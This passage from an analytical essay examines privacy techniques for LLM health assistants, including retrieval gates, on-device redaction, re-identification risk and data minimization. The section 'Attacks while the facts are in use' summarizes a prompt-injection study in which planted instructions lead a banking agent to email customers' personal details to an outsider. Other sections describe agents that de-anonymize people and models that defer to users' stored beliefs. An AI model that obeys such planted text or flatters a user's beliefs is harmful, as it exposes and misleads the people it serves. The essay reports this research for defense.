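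Hannoon and colleagues instead propose leaving every memory in the prompt, grouped under headings such as "health" and "schedule". When the software could also create new headings, leakage fell by 8.8 percentage points on average, and failures to use helpful memories fell slightly, to 20.7%. When they also instructed the model to ignore memories unless clearly necessary, leakage was 25.4% and failures to use helpful memories were 30.7%. On this benchmark, grouping plus the instruction reduced leakage about as much as the stricter search did, with fewer than half as many missed memories.

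This is a serious problem for anyone who wants retrieval mainly to stop a model from bringing up irrelevant facts. It matters less to a deployer that wants fewer copies of Maria's data at other companies, because grouping does not eliminate any of the 480 transmissions.

Similarity is also a poor guide to what a task requires. If Maria asks whether she can have a glass of wine, her question isn't very similar to "metformin", but heavy drinking can be dangerous with that drug. A fixed rule that fetches her medicines and allergies whenever she asks about something she might swallow would cover both the wine and the amoxicillin. The deployer could also send the most critical fact, her allergy, with every call and fetch the rest when needed. That would bring the total to at most 48 + 40 = 88, still less than a fifth of the full-profile figure.

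### Facts the gate lets through

When AirGapAgent's minimizer shared details it should have withheld, they were mostly milder facts. In the harder version of the test, it never wrongly shared a Social Security number or a list of medications. But it shared the user's exercise hours in 60% of the cases where they were inappropriate, the age in 50% and the name in 37%. Some of the labels behind these figures are debatable. For example, vacation preferences were labeled appropriate to share when arranging a job interview, on the grounds that the employer might need them to schedule shifts.

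The description of the task mattered more. When the researchers gave AirGapAgent only the general area, such as health care, instead of the specific task, its protection of private information fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. If a gate is given only the fact that Maria has a health question, it has reason to let through her diabetes, dose, allergy and depression together. If it is also given the fact that she is checking a new antibiotic, it can leave out the depression, unless she takes medicine for it. Much of the benefit of retrieval therefore depends on identifying the task, which is easy for a pill reminder and hard for a general-purpose assistant.

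### Harmless facts that reveal something together

A gate that checks facts one at a time can approve several facts that are revealing only in combination. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told*, built a benchmark called MemJoin to test this. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session the user mentions the code used to book it, and in a later one comes across a directory that lists the code as a counseling program at a named clinic. Together, the sessions show that the user is attending counseling at that clinic on that date. The agent might then disclose this while preparing a packing list.

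MemJoin contains 288 invented histories of this kind, each followed by an ordinary task that doesn't require the sensitive connection. The researchers used checker models to confirm that no single session revealed the connection. They tested six memory systems that each retrieved at most five records, and counted a disclosure when at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date. When Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, wrote the answers, disclosure occurred in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases with the memory systems and in 22.9% with the full history in the context.

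Retrieval therefore reduced the problem by roughly 40% to 75%, although some of the reduction came from losing information. In the system with the lowest disclosure rate, all three details reached the model in only 60% of trials. Retrieval also caused some new disclosures. With a system called A-Mem, 15 of the 40 disclosed cases did not occur when the model had the full history, possibly because the shorter context put the connected records side by side.

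Yang and colleagues then tried five countermeasures on two of the systems.

| Countermeasure | Disclosure, A-Mem | Disclosure, MemGPT | Tasks completed, A-Mem | Tasks completed, MemGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 18.1% |
| Stricter privacy instruction | 13.2% | 5.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Masking or blurring personal details | 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| Removing names and codes shared between records | 5.6% | 1.4% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
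| Retrieving only one record | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Filtering the finished answer | 0% | 0.3% | 27.8% | 28.1% |

Filtering the finished answer appears to work best, but its gain in completed tasks came mainly from tasks that required the answer to omit unrelated personal details. The filter also runs only after the provider has received all the data. Removing the shared names and codes made the model refuse more often and help less on tasks that depended on the content of the records. Few tasks were completed under any condition, even with the full history, so the smaller differences in those columns mean little.

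Retrieving a single record is the countermeasure closest to a strict gate, and it eliminated the disclosures with a moderate downside. It would work better for Maria's allergy, which answers a question by itself, than for a task that draws on several facts. A short profile with fixed fields also gives the model fewer clues to connect than notes saved from months of conversation.

### Attacks while the facts are in use

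Retrieval doesn't protect the facts it fetches. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tested this with an invented banking agent that handled a customer's accounts. They planted instructions in the data the agent read, telling it to email the customer's personal details to an outsider. The attack targeted whatever the agent had seen while doing its job, which would include any fetched facts.

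Across 16 banking tasks and six models, the attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average. When an attack asked only for a password, the models usually refused, but they often disclosed other details, such as an account balance or an address. With GPT-4o, two defenses reduced the success rate to zero. One used a separate program to scan incoming data for planted instructions, and the other repeated the customer's request after each step.

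The earlier zeros did not hold when the researchers expanded the set to 48 tasks. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded about 15% of the time without defenses, and no defense stopped all of them. The scanner still came close, but it made the agent considerably less useful. These models are now old and the attacks were simple, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Newer models may resist the same attacks better, but attackers have also had time to improve.

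A defender of retrieval can reply that it limits the damage from a successful attack. If Maria pastes in a web page with planted instructions while asking about amoxicillin, the attacker could obtain her allergy and dose but not her employer or her daughter's name. This reply holds only if the planted text can't trigger another fetch, which is a good reason to use a gate rather than give the model a search tool. The deployer can also limit other tools to those the task requires. Maria's assistant, for example, doesn't need to send email while it checks an antibiotic. Alizadeh and colleagues found that limiting GPT-4o's tools in this way cut successful attacks to 3.1% on the original 16 tasks.

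## The case for removing details before the prompt leaves the device

A gate controls which stored facts the deployer adds to a request, but not what Maria types. If she pastes in a letter from her clinic and asks what one sentence means, her date of birth and insurance number go to the inference provider along with the question. On-device redaction uses a filter on her phone to remove such details before the phone sends anything.

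People often include more personal detail than a task needs. Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Users From Themselves*, examined 11,305 single-message conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. A large model flagged about 8,000 as possible oversharing, and the researchers kept 2,849 (25% of the full sample) as clear cases. In one, a user asking about the likely outcomes of an evening run gave the time, the place and the names of two companions.

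Like retrieval, redaction keeps details from reaching the provider. Maria can also check the redacted message on her screen before she sends it, whereas she can't inspect a deployer's gate.

### From the phone to the model and back

The filter first looks for personal details in the message. It can be a pattern matcher, which recognizes a phone number by its format, or a small language model, which can also identify "Lucia" as a person from the surrounding words. The software then redacts, abstracts or retains each detail. It saves every placeholder and its original in a table on the phone, sends the cleaned message, and uses the table to restore the originals in the answer. *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* (2024), a survey, describes an early system that likewise de-identifies text locally, calls a cloud model and recovers the originals locally.

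Suppose Maria types this:

> I'm Maria Alvarez, 58, of 14 Mill Lane. I take 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day for type 2 diabetes, and penicillin gives me hives. My dentist has prescribed amoxicillin. Can I take it? Please also write a text to my daughter Lucia, who is about to pick it up.

Her phone sends this:

> I'm [NAME1], I'm in my fifties, and I live at [ADDRESS1]. I take 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day for type 2 diabetes, and penicillin gives me hives. My dentist has prescribed amoxicillin. Can I take it? Please also write a text to my daughter [NAME2], who is about to pick it up.

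The model returns a warning that she should not take the amoxicillin and a draft text that begins "Hi [NAME2]". The phone changes this to "Hi Lucia". The table has three entries, for the two names and the address. The age has no entry because the answer doesn't require the exact number.

Small errors in the replacement step can spoil the result. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) dealt with several when building *Rescriber*, a browser extension that cleans prompts to ChatGPT. It replaces longer details first because it might otherwise match the age "15" inside the year "2015". In early testing, it masked a person's full name in one form but missed the same name written with a comma.

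### What redaction hides

Redaction can remove Maria's name from a medical question, but it has to leave in her diabetes, metformin dose and penicillin allergy because the answer depends on them. The provider still learns these details, but the message no longer links them to her by name.

If the phone held Maria's full profile and filtered it before each of the 40 daily calls, it would replace her name, address, phone number, employer, insurance number and daughter's name with placeholders. This would halve the number of facts sent each day, from 480 to 240, but all 160 transmissions about her health would remain. Retrieval reduces those too, so a deployer has good reason to combine it with filtering.

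A filter can also remove health details that the question doesn't need. Ngong and colleagues built a system in which a local model identifies the user's task, sorts the sensitive details into essential and non-essential, and rewrites the prompt. In their example, Jane, a single parent of two with newly diagnosed diabetes, asks about affordable treatment. The system keeps "diabetes" and removes her name and family situation. For Maria's question about amoxicillin, it could drop any mention of her past depression.

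The same example shows how hard it is to separate essential details from non-essential ones. The system also classifies "affordable" as non-essential, so the rewritten prompt includes only "treatment options for diabetes", and Jane would get an answer that doesn't account for what she can afford.

The rewrites scored fairly well overall on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 prompts per model, a judge model gave them 0.80 to 0.86 for privacy and 0.83 to 0.86 for usefulness. Ngong and colleagues also compared their system with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding standard identifiers, on 20 prompts. Both scored about 0.7 for privacy, but their system scored 1.0 for usefulness and Presidio scored 0.89.

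In an evaluation with 24 people, 76% preferred the rewritten prompts and 86% thought the rewrites kept the essential information, although these percentages fit 21 respondents better than 24. The participants judged only the prompts, so the study doesn't show whether people would be happy with the model's answers.

The automatic privacy scores can also miss personal details. One user asked for a Valentine's Day poem for his wife and gave her name. The rewrite kept her name and dropped any mention of a wife or the holiday, yet it received a perfect privacy score. Some prompts can't be reworded, such as a request to translate a legal document word for word. Placeholders would suit that task better, since a translator rarely needs the real names.

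### Leaving the choice to the user

Rescriber highlights names, addresses, dates, health information and other details, and lets the user choose which to replace or make more general. In the researchers' example, a student asks how to handle a party invitation for a friend who is allergic to alcohol. She replaces the friend's name, makes their ages less specific and keeps the allergy.

The researchers tested the extension with 12 ChatGPT users, all of whom already had privacy concerns. Participants were satisfied with ChatGPT's answer in 49 of 58 attempts, or 84%. The rate was lower for their own prompts (25 of 32) than for the researchers' examples (24 of 26). Many participants didn't want to share their most sensitive prompts in a recorded session, so the study provides little evidence about the cases where redaction matters most.

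Each participant tried two versions, one using Llama3-8B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, and the other using OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On a separate set of 240 texts, Llama3-8B found 52% of the personal details and GPT-4o found 87%, but participants rated the two versions about equally. With 12 people, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that users don't easily notice what a filter has missed. A weak filter could therefore make Maria feel safe enough to type more than she otherwise would.

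The GPT-4o version was only a benchmark, since it sends the unfiltered prompt to OpenAI. On a Mac Mini, the small model took 7 seconds per text on average and up to 32. Some participants disliked the interruption even when they valued the protection.

### Asking a different question, or asking nobody

A local model can write a new prompt instead of editing the user's message. In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), a local model turns the private request into a more general prompt for a stronger remote model, then combines the remote answer with the original request. For example, if a user wants to paraphrase a message about a named customer's clothing order, the remote model might receive a request to paraphrase a message about "a customer's attire".

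The researchers tested this on 237 real requests that contained personal details, mostly job and visa applications, financial or company information, and quoted emails. A judge model decided whether each answer was at least as good as the one the user had received from ChatGPT or GPT-4.

| Who answered | Answers at least as good | Personal details sent |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model, original prompt | 88.2% | 100% |
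| Remote model, redacted prompt | 77.2% | 0% |
| PAPILLON, local and remote models together | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Local model alone | 81.5% | 0% |

Plain redaction lowered quality by 11 percentage points. This probably overstates the loss for a pipeline like Maria's, because the redaction replaced every detail with the same marker, which makes it hard to tell people apart or restore their names.

The last row of the table shows the extreme case of on-device redaction, in which the whole model runs locally and no prompt leaves the device. The local model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored higher alone than the remote model did with redacted prompts. Adding the remote model through PAPILLON raised the score by only another 4 points and introduced some leakage. The judge model agreed with human raters only 65% to 71% of the time, so a 4-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

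These models date from 2024, and both local and remote models have improved since. The researchers ran the local ones on a data-center graphics processor, not a phone. For a pill reminder, though, a small model may be enough for most calls, since confirming that Maria took her morning tablet requires little medical knowledge. Suppose her phone handled 35 of the 40 daily calls and sent the other five, each as a fresh conversation, to a remote model with three clinical facts and no name. The total would be 3 × 5 = 15 transmissions a day. However, the small model might answer a question it should have passed on, and a bad answer about amoxicillin could hurt Maria more than a leak would.

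PAPILLON can also get the request wrong. In one case, the local model turned a request to rewrite an email into a question about cheap transportation. The benchmark includes few medical facts, which the researchers acknowledge are harder to identify and extract than names.

### Encrypting names and blurring numbers

A placeholder such as "[NAME1]" shows that something is missing. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) instead uses format-preserving encryption, which turns a 16-digit card number into a different 16-digit number. The user's device decrypts these values in the model's answer with a secret key, so it doesn't have to store a growing table of people's details.

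For numbers whose size affects the answer, such as an age or a salary, the software adds random noise. It replaces the true value *x* with the value *i* with a probability proportional to

e^(−ε|*x* − *i*|/2)

A smaller ε means more noise. At ε = 1, the software would send Maria's true age about a quarter of the time and a number within three years of it about 83% of the time. For any two true ages *x* and *x*′, the probabilities of sending a given number differ by a factor of at most e^(ε|*x* − *x*′|). An observer therefore can't be confident that Maria is 58 and not 59, but can easily tell that she isn't 20.

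The same noise would be dangerous if the software applied it to her metformin dose, because the model would give advice about a dose she doesn't take, and the software can't remove the noise from the answer afterwards. The dose has to stay as it is, so the guarantee can't cover it. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also say that their system doesn't address information that comes from the wider meaning of a prompt, such as a user's mental health.

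The approach works well when the answer doesn't depend on the hidden values. Translations were about as good with the substitutes as with the originals, and the models answered every question correctly in two tests that required looking up facts in a document. Preserving the format helped a lot. In a test with 31 lookup questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 71% with random strings and to 77% with substitutes in the wrong format. The models did worse on questions that required arithmetic on blurred financial figures, with a median error of about 4% at ε = 1.

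A drawback of the key is that the encryption is deterministic, so the same name always produces the same substitute. A provider that sees one substitute 40 times a day can connect those prompts to one person, even without knowing who she is.

### Details the filter misses

None of this protects a detail the filter misses. Newer detectors are much better than Rescriber's small model, at least on familiar kinds of text. In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free model that can run in a web browser or on a laptop. It found 98% of the personal information in a standard benchmark, measured by token, and 94% of what it flagged was correct.

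Privacy Filter looks for eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It has no category for health, so it should leave Maria's allergy in the prompt, which suits her question. But it also has no category for employers, so her workplace would probably stay in the prompt too.

Privacy Filter did worse on text like Maria's. On a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions, it found 80% of the labeled information, and only 41% of what it flagged was correct. This was partly because the test labeled only details about the person asking and counted other people's names as errors. After OpenAI trained the model on a tenth of the available examples, both figures rose to 96%. A deployer could do the same with its own examples, but a user who installs the standard version gets the lower accuracy.

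The model also detects personal details less reliably in short messages and in languages other than English. In a test with invented sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "my home landline number" but 32% of those that stood alone. Its overall detection rate in this kind of test was 96% in English and between 72% and 82% in eleven other languages.

Even a low miss rate compounds when a message contains several identifying details. Suppose there are five and the filter detects each one independently. It would remove all five about 90% of the time if it caught 98% of details, 33% of the time if it caught 80%, and 4% of the time if it caught 52%. One miss can also undo earlier removals, because if a user's surname gets through once, the provider can attach it to everything else in that conversation.

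Medical researchers have studied how to remove personal details from text for two decades because hospitals need to take names out of patient records before sharing them. Their results depend heavily on the text. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) cites a study in which local language models removed about 99.2% of identifiers from 250 clinical letters. But *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found just 39% of the names in an unfamiliar set of nursing notes, where simple dictionary tools found 97%. A filter for Maria's phone should probably use both a model and a dictionary tool.

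Removing too much can be just as serious. If the filter replaced "penicillin" with a placeholder, the model would answer the amoxicillin question without the most important fact, much as it would after a failed retrieval. Maria could catch the mistake by reading the cleaned message, but she may stop checking after a few weeks of correct ones. OpenAI recommends human review in medical settings and says Privacy Filter is not an anonymization tool.

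### Identifying people from what remains

Even a perfect filter would leave clues to a person's identity. Suppose Maria's message said that she is 58 and named her town of 10,000 people, 130 of whom are her age. If 15% of them have type 2 diabetes and 10% of those are allergic to penicillin, the description fits about two people. If the message says only "in my fifties" and she lives in a country of 50 million, it fits almost 100,000. Making her age less precise and removing her town therefore provide most of the protection. An attacker would still need another source that lists her conditions.

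Longer texts contain far more identifying details, and AI agents have made it cheap to search for a match. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names, handles and links from summaries of posts by 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. An agent with web search correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had not tried to hide their identities, and the researchers say most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

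The same agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews about their use of AI, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The researchers had to check these matches by hand and couldn't be certain of all of them.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) measured how much redaction helps. They generated 822 interviews based on real people with public websites, so they knew each person's identity. The best models identified about 48% of the people. Wen and Li then masked names, places and organizations in a sample of interviews whose subjects the models could identify. At least one model still found the right person in 85% of the masked interviews. Replacing the identifying details with plausible false ones worked better and cut average accuracy by half, but false details in a medical question could be worse than none.

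More thorough rewriting can prevent most of these identifications. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested a method called AURA on 53 real interviews that an earlier attack had linked to specific people. After Presidio removed the standard identifiers, attacking models still identified 26 to 40 of the 53. After AURA also rewrote other revealing details, they identified 0 to 7, and the text kept about three quarters of the information a researcher would want.

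The rewriting step works with open models that a well-equipped user could run at home. But in tests of those models, AURA first used a separate model with web search to identify the revealing details in the interview. A phone that sent Maria's message to such a model would have disclosed the details it was meant to protect. AURA also rewrites the text in several rounds, which makes sense before publishing an interview but would be slow in a chat.

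All of these subjects had left traces online that an agent could find. Maria's diabetes is probably not on a public website, and a single question about an antibiotic is much less distinctive than an interview about someone's research. But the risk grows as the record gets longer. Over months she might mention her job, her daughter's school and a local festival, and a standard filter might not remove these details. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) describes how researchers re-identified people in Google search data prepared under the European Commission's proposed anonymization measures, partly by looking for queries in which users wrote about themselves.

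Users are not good at spotting such clues. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short invented comments and asked what a language model could infer about the writer. Participants recognized the relevant attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% expected from guessing. They did worst with occupation. A model inferred that one writer was a taxi driver from a remark that people respected the writer more for "driving them around".

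The researchers then told participants which attribute the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Participants succeeded 28% of the time, and ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded 50%. Rescriber's placeholders worked in 24% of the comments where it detected something, and its abstractions worked in 12%. For example, it abstracted "my wife" to "a family member", and the model still guessed that the writer was married. Rescriber's designers didn't intend it to block inferences, so this is a harder test than it was built for. Still, a filter that asks Maria to approve each change depends on a judgment that most people make badly.

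Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful. Deleting the clue, making it more general or adding ambiguity worked better.

### Who can use this design

On-device redaction works best when the user types everything into a chat. An assistant like Maria's usually stores her profile on the deployer's server. Her phone could replace her name with a placeholder, but the server would then add her profile, including her name, before forwarding the request. An extension like Rescriber can't redact text that never passes through her device.

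The deployer could move the profile to Maria's phone and let the app assemble each request there. This would give her the full benefit of the design, but the deployer would have to rebuild much of the product. Her pharmacy would need a way to send records to the phone, she could lose the profile along with the phone, and the assistant couldn't prepare a personal reminder while the phone was off.

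It is easier for the deployer to run the filter on its own server, just before it sends the request to the inference provider. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues designed their software so that a whole organization could share it, and since July AWS's *OpenAI privacy-filter for PII detection and masking is now available* (2026) has offered Privacy Filter to companies that build on Amazon's cloud. The deployer still sees everything, so Maria has to trust it, but the provider receives only placeholders. (Whether such a prompt is still personal data in the provider's hands is a question for European law.)

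Unlike a filter for free text, a server-side filter can replace Maria's name, address and insurance number without having to detect them, because the deployer already has those exact strings in its database. It needs a detector only for what she types and for documents she uploads.

The benefit also depends on what else the provider knows. If Maria uses ChatGPT directly, she may be logged in to an account with her name and payment details, so a placeholder in the message does little to hide her from OpenAI. If she uses the deployer's assistant, her requests can reach the provider under the deployer's account, mixed with those of thousands of other patients. Removing her name then makes her much harder to identify.

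## How much personal detail do tasks need?

The full profile is easy to defend if most of its facts improve most answers. If most of them improve nothing, a deployer can remove them without making answers worse, provided it can identify the few that matter. Zhou and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure how much detail tasks need. They defined the best version of a message as the most private one that still gets a good enough answer, and used nine models to search for that version for each of 533 messages.

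### Searching for the smallest sufficient prompt

To run the search, they had to turn the formula's terms into tests. Utility became pass or fail. For open-ended messages, GPT-4o compared the restored answer with the model's answer to the original message and passed it if it covered every key point the user had raised. For multiple-choice questions, the model had to pick the right option five times out of five. Privacy became a comparison between two versions of the same message. A small model, trained on the judgments of a larger one, chose the more private version. It agreed with human annotators 71% of the time, and 89% of the time on pairs where at least four in five annotators agreed with each other. (They did so on fewer than half of the pairs, so people's own sense of what is more private varies a lot.)

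The search, called freeze-then-search, has two stages. In the first, the software replaces one detail at a time with a placeholder, then with a vaguer description, leaving the others unchanged. If the answer fails both times, the software freezes the detail, which then stays in the message. The second stage starts from the most heavily redacted version that the first stage allows. If that version fails, the software creates new ones by relaxing a single detail by one step, from placeholder to vaguer description or from vaguer description to original. It always tests the most private remaining version next and stops at the first one that passes. With *n* unfrozen details there are up to 3^*n* versions, or 729 for six details, so testing them in a good order saves a lot of time.

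In the paper's example, a user asks for an itinerary for a trip to Munnar and Tekkady in Kerala, with flights from Hyderabad to Kochi. The final version replaces Kerala with a placeholder and Munnar with "a popular hill station in South India". It also makes the two flight cities vaguer, but keeps Tekkady and the travel dates.

The second stage catches a problem that testing details one at a time would miss. If Maria's message mentions both metformin and type 2 diabetes, redacting either one may do no harm, because each suggests the other. Redacting both could remove any indication of what she is being treated for.

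### What the models could do without

The open-ended messages, each containing at least three kinds of personal detail, came from ShareGPT and WildChat, another collection of real chats. The multiple-choice questions came from MedQA (medical exams) and CaseHOLD (court decisions).

| Model | Redacted, chats | Abstracted, chats | Retained, chats | Retained, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 1.1% |
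| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 10.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 56.2% |

In the chats, GPT-5 kept its quality with 85.7% of the details redacted and another 8.6% abstracted. For the smallest model, those figures were only 19.3% and 11.0%. Larger models generally needed fewer details, though EXAONE needed more than a Qwen model less than a quarter of its size. This pattern is good for privacy because the strongest models, which need the fewest details, mostly run on other companies' servers, where disclosing a detail harms privacy most. A small model on Maria's phone needs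 more details, but they never leave the phone.

GPT-5 needed the exact value of only 85 of the 1,190 details in the ShareGPT messages, and 74 of those were places or times. It did without 94% of the names and 96% of the organizations. It could also do without 43 of the 49 health details, but that is a small sample, and a health detail in a cover letter is very different from one in a question about a drug. The chats are therefore good evidence that models rarely need identifiers, but weak evidence about whether they need clinical facts.

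Of the details in the ShareGPT messages that either GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 could do without, 85% were unnecessary for both. A deployer that switches from one strong model to another could probably keep most of its list of unnecessary fields, but it should still test the new model.

GPT-4o might have accepted answers that a person would find worse, so Zhou and colleagues also asked 90 people in the United States to compare answers to original and minimized messages. For this test, GPT-4o scored answers out of ten. When it accepted only a perfect score, 33% of the comparisons favored the original answer, 31% favored the minimized one and the rest were ties. When it also accepted a nine, 43% favored the original and 27% the minimized one. People evidently noticed a small loss in quality, so a filter that only approximates the search will probably make some answers noticeably worse.

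The researchers then tested whether other models could recover the missing details. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash read the minimized message and guessed what each replacement stood for. Depending on the dataset, they recovered 3% to 8% of the redacted details and 6% to 15% of the abstracted ones. In a second test on WildChat, the attacking model's first guess at a name was right 90% of the time with the original message and never with the minimized one. For occupations, the rate fell from 85% to 8%. GPT-5 did little better as an attacker.

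A low recovery rate doesn't show that a message is anonymous, because these attackers had only the text and were trying to recover the missing words. The agents that identified people from redacted interviews and forum posts could search the web and were trying to find the person.

### Why the medical exam result doesn't settle the matter

Of the 976 details in the MedQA questions, 743 were clinical facts. GPT-5 still chose the right answers when 95% of those facts and every patient's age and gender were redacted. On its face, this suggests that a model can do medicine without knowing much about the patient.

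I would not send Maria's question about amoxicillin on that basis.

The questions were multiple choice, so the options and the remaining text helped narrow down the answer, whereas Maria's question has no options. The researchers also kept a question only if all nine models, including the tiny Qwen model, had answered it correctly in five runs. This filter let them attribute any later mistake to the missing details, but it left only questions that even the weakest model got right.

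Memorization is another possible explanation. MedQA dates from 2020, and Zhou and colleagues caution that its test questions may have been in the models' training data. A model that has memorized a question doesn't need the patient's symptoms to answer it. The smallest model needed 62% of the clinical details in exact form, which would fit either explanation, since larger models both memorize more and reason better.

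In other work on MedQA, the effect of removing details varied by model. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) withheld parts of the case, such as the patient's history, examination findings or test results. GPT-4o remained fairly stable, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse without the past medical history, and the paper recommends giving models complete information. Abinitha Gourabathina, who studies medical uses of language models at MIT, objected more broadly to such tests, telling MIT News that developers often train and test models on exam questions and then use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

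### Asking the model what it needs

The search can't run inside a live product because it starts by getting an answer to the original message with every detail included. A deployer could instead try asking a model which details to keep. Zhou and colleagues tried this by giving each model the message and a list of its details, and asking it to choose, for each detail, the most private action that would not reduce quality.

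The models kept far more detail than the search showed they needed. On ShareGPT, GPT-5 chose to redact 14% of the details, abstract 56% and retain 31%, although the search had shown that it could do without 83% of them entirely. Mistral's model chose to abstract 97%. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers removed the instruction about which action to prefer.

Some of this caution looks reasonable on the medical questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 97% of the clinical details, which counts as oversharing because the model could often pick the right option without them, but a pharmacist who asked for the same details before advising a patient would just be careful. The result is more damaging for names, web addresses and email addresses, which several models made vaguer when a placeholder would have worked.

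This is a problem for any gate that relies on a model's own judgment, and a reason to use the fixed table of permitted fields instead. The deployer of a pill reminder can run the search in advance on invented patients, find which fields each kind of task requires, and list them in the table. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar approach for free text, in which the search produces training examples for a small model that runs on the user's device and makes the choice there.

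### Details that make answers worse

An unnecessary fact can do harm even if it never leaks. In PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues gave each model an average of ten stored facts, about as many as Maria's profile contains. The median failure rate for facts that intruded from another part of the user's life was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen3 model. The test counted a failure if any of three answers went wrong. Facts about a user's education and early experiences intruded most often in answers about health, 61% of the time.

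The harm depended on which facts the model had. When the researchers randomly swapped the stored facts between test cases, the failure rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of what it had been. Models can ignore unrelated facts fairly easily, but they are more likely to use facts that seem related to the question. Maria's insurance number is therefore unlikely to distort an answer about sleep, but her past depression might. The insurance number is still a privacy risk, so privacy and accuracy are reasons to remove different parts of her profile.

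Stored beliefs harmed answers the most. PersistBench pairs 200 neutral questions with memories of the user's beliefs or self-image, and the median model failed 98% of the questions by deferring to those memories. Even GPT-5.2 failed 59%. If an assistant had saved that Maria thinks herbal remedies are safer than pills, and she asked whether a supplement was safe to take with metformin, it might play down the risk to fit her view. None of Maria's twelve facts is a belief, so this problem matters more for general assistants with broader memories.

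PersistBench also includes 100 questions that require stored facts. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of those facts in 2% of cases, compared with 23% for GPT-5.2, which was the best at ignoring irrelevant ones. Across all 18 models, the ability to use relevant facts was only weakly related to the ability to ignore irrelevant ones, so a deployer can't assume a model that doesn't mention Maria's depression will also account for her allergy. All these failure rates come from deliberately difficult cases and from models that are about a year old.

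Demographic labels can change medical advice too. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Omar, Soffer and colleagues. The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different descriptions of the patient. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Clinical guidelines did not support these differences.

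Maria's profile doesn't list her race or income, but her employer and address suggest her income, and her name suggests her gender and perhaps her ethnicity. Replacing her name, employer and address with placeholders could make the advice fairer as well as more private. Age is harder to handle because it can bias a model but can also matter clinically.

The wording around the facts can also have an effect. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) found that changing non-clinical features of patients' messages changed the models' treatment recommendations. This is further evidence that text with no medical relevance can influence medical advice, although data minimization doesn't address the problem directly, because a user's writing style isn't a field that a deployer can delete.

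### Details that make answers safer

The best evidence in favor of personal context comes from real health conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first scored the safety of the answers without any information about the user. It then rescored 5,657 of the conversations with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness or financial trouble.

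With the profile, about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe turned out to be high-risk for the person asking, and this share was nearly the same in all four countries. The largest increase was in fitness advice, where the high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. Exercise that suits most people can injure someone who has recently had surgery. Only 6% to 10% of the conversations that had seemed high-risk turned out to be low-risk.

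These profiles contained no names or other identifying details. The facts that changed the scores were about people's health and circumstances. This fits the finding from the ShareGPT messages that models usually don't need identifiers.

The study measures how much a judge misses without the profile. It doesn't show that ChatGPT would have given safer answers with it, and some of the evidence suggests otherwise. In the high-risk cases the researchers read, the user had usually already mentioned the relevant condition, in that conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to the user but did not add the warnings the condition called for. The judge is also a language model, not a clinician, and may be quicker to find danger when it has just read a list of illnesses.

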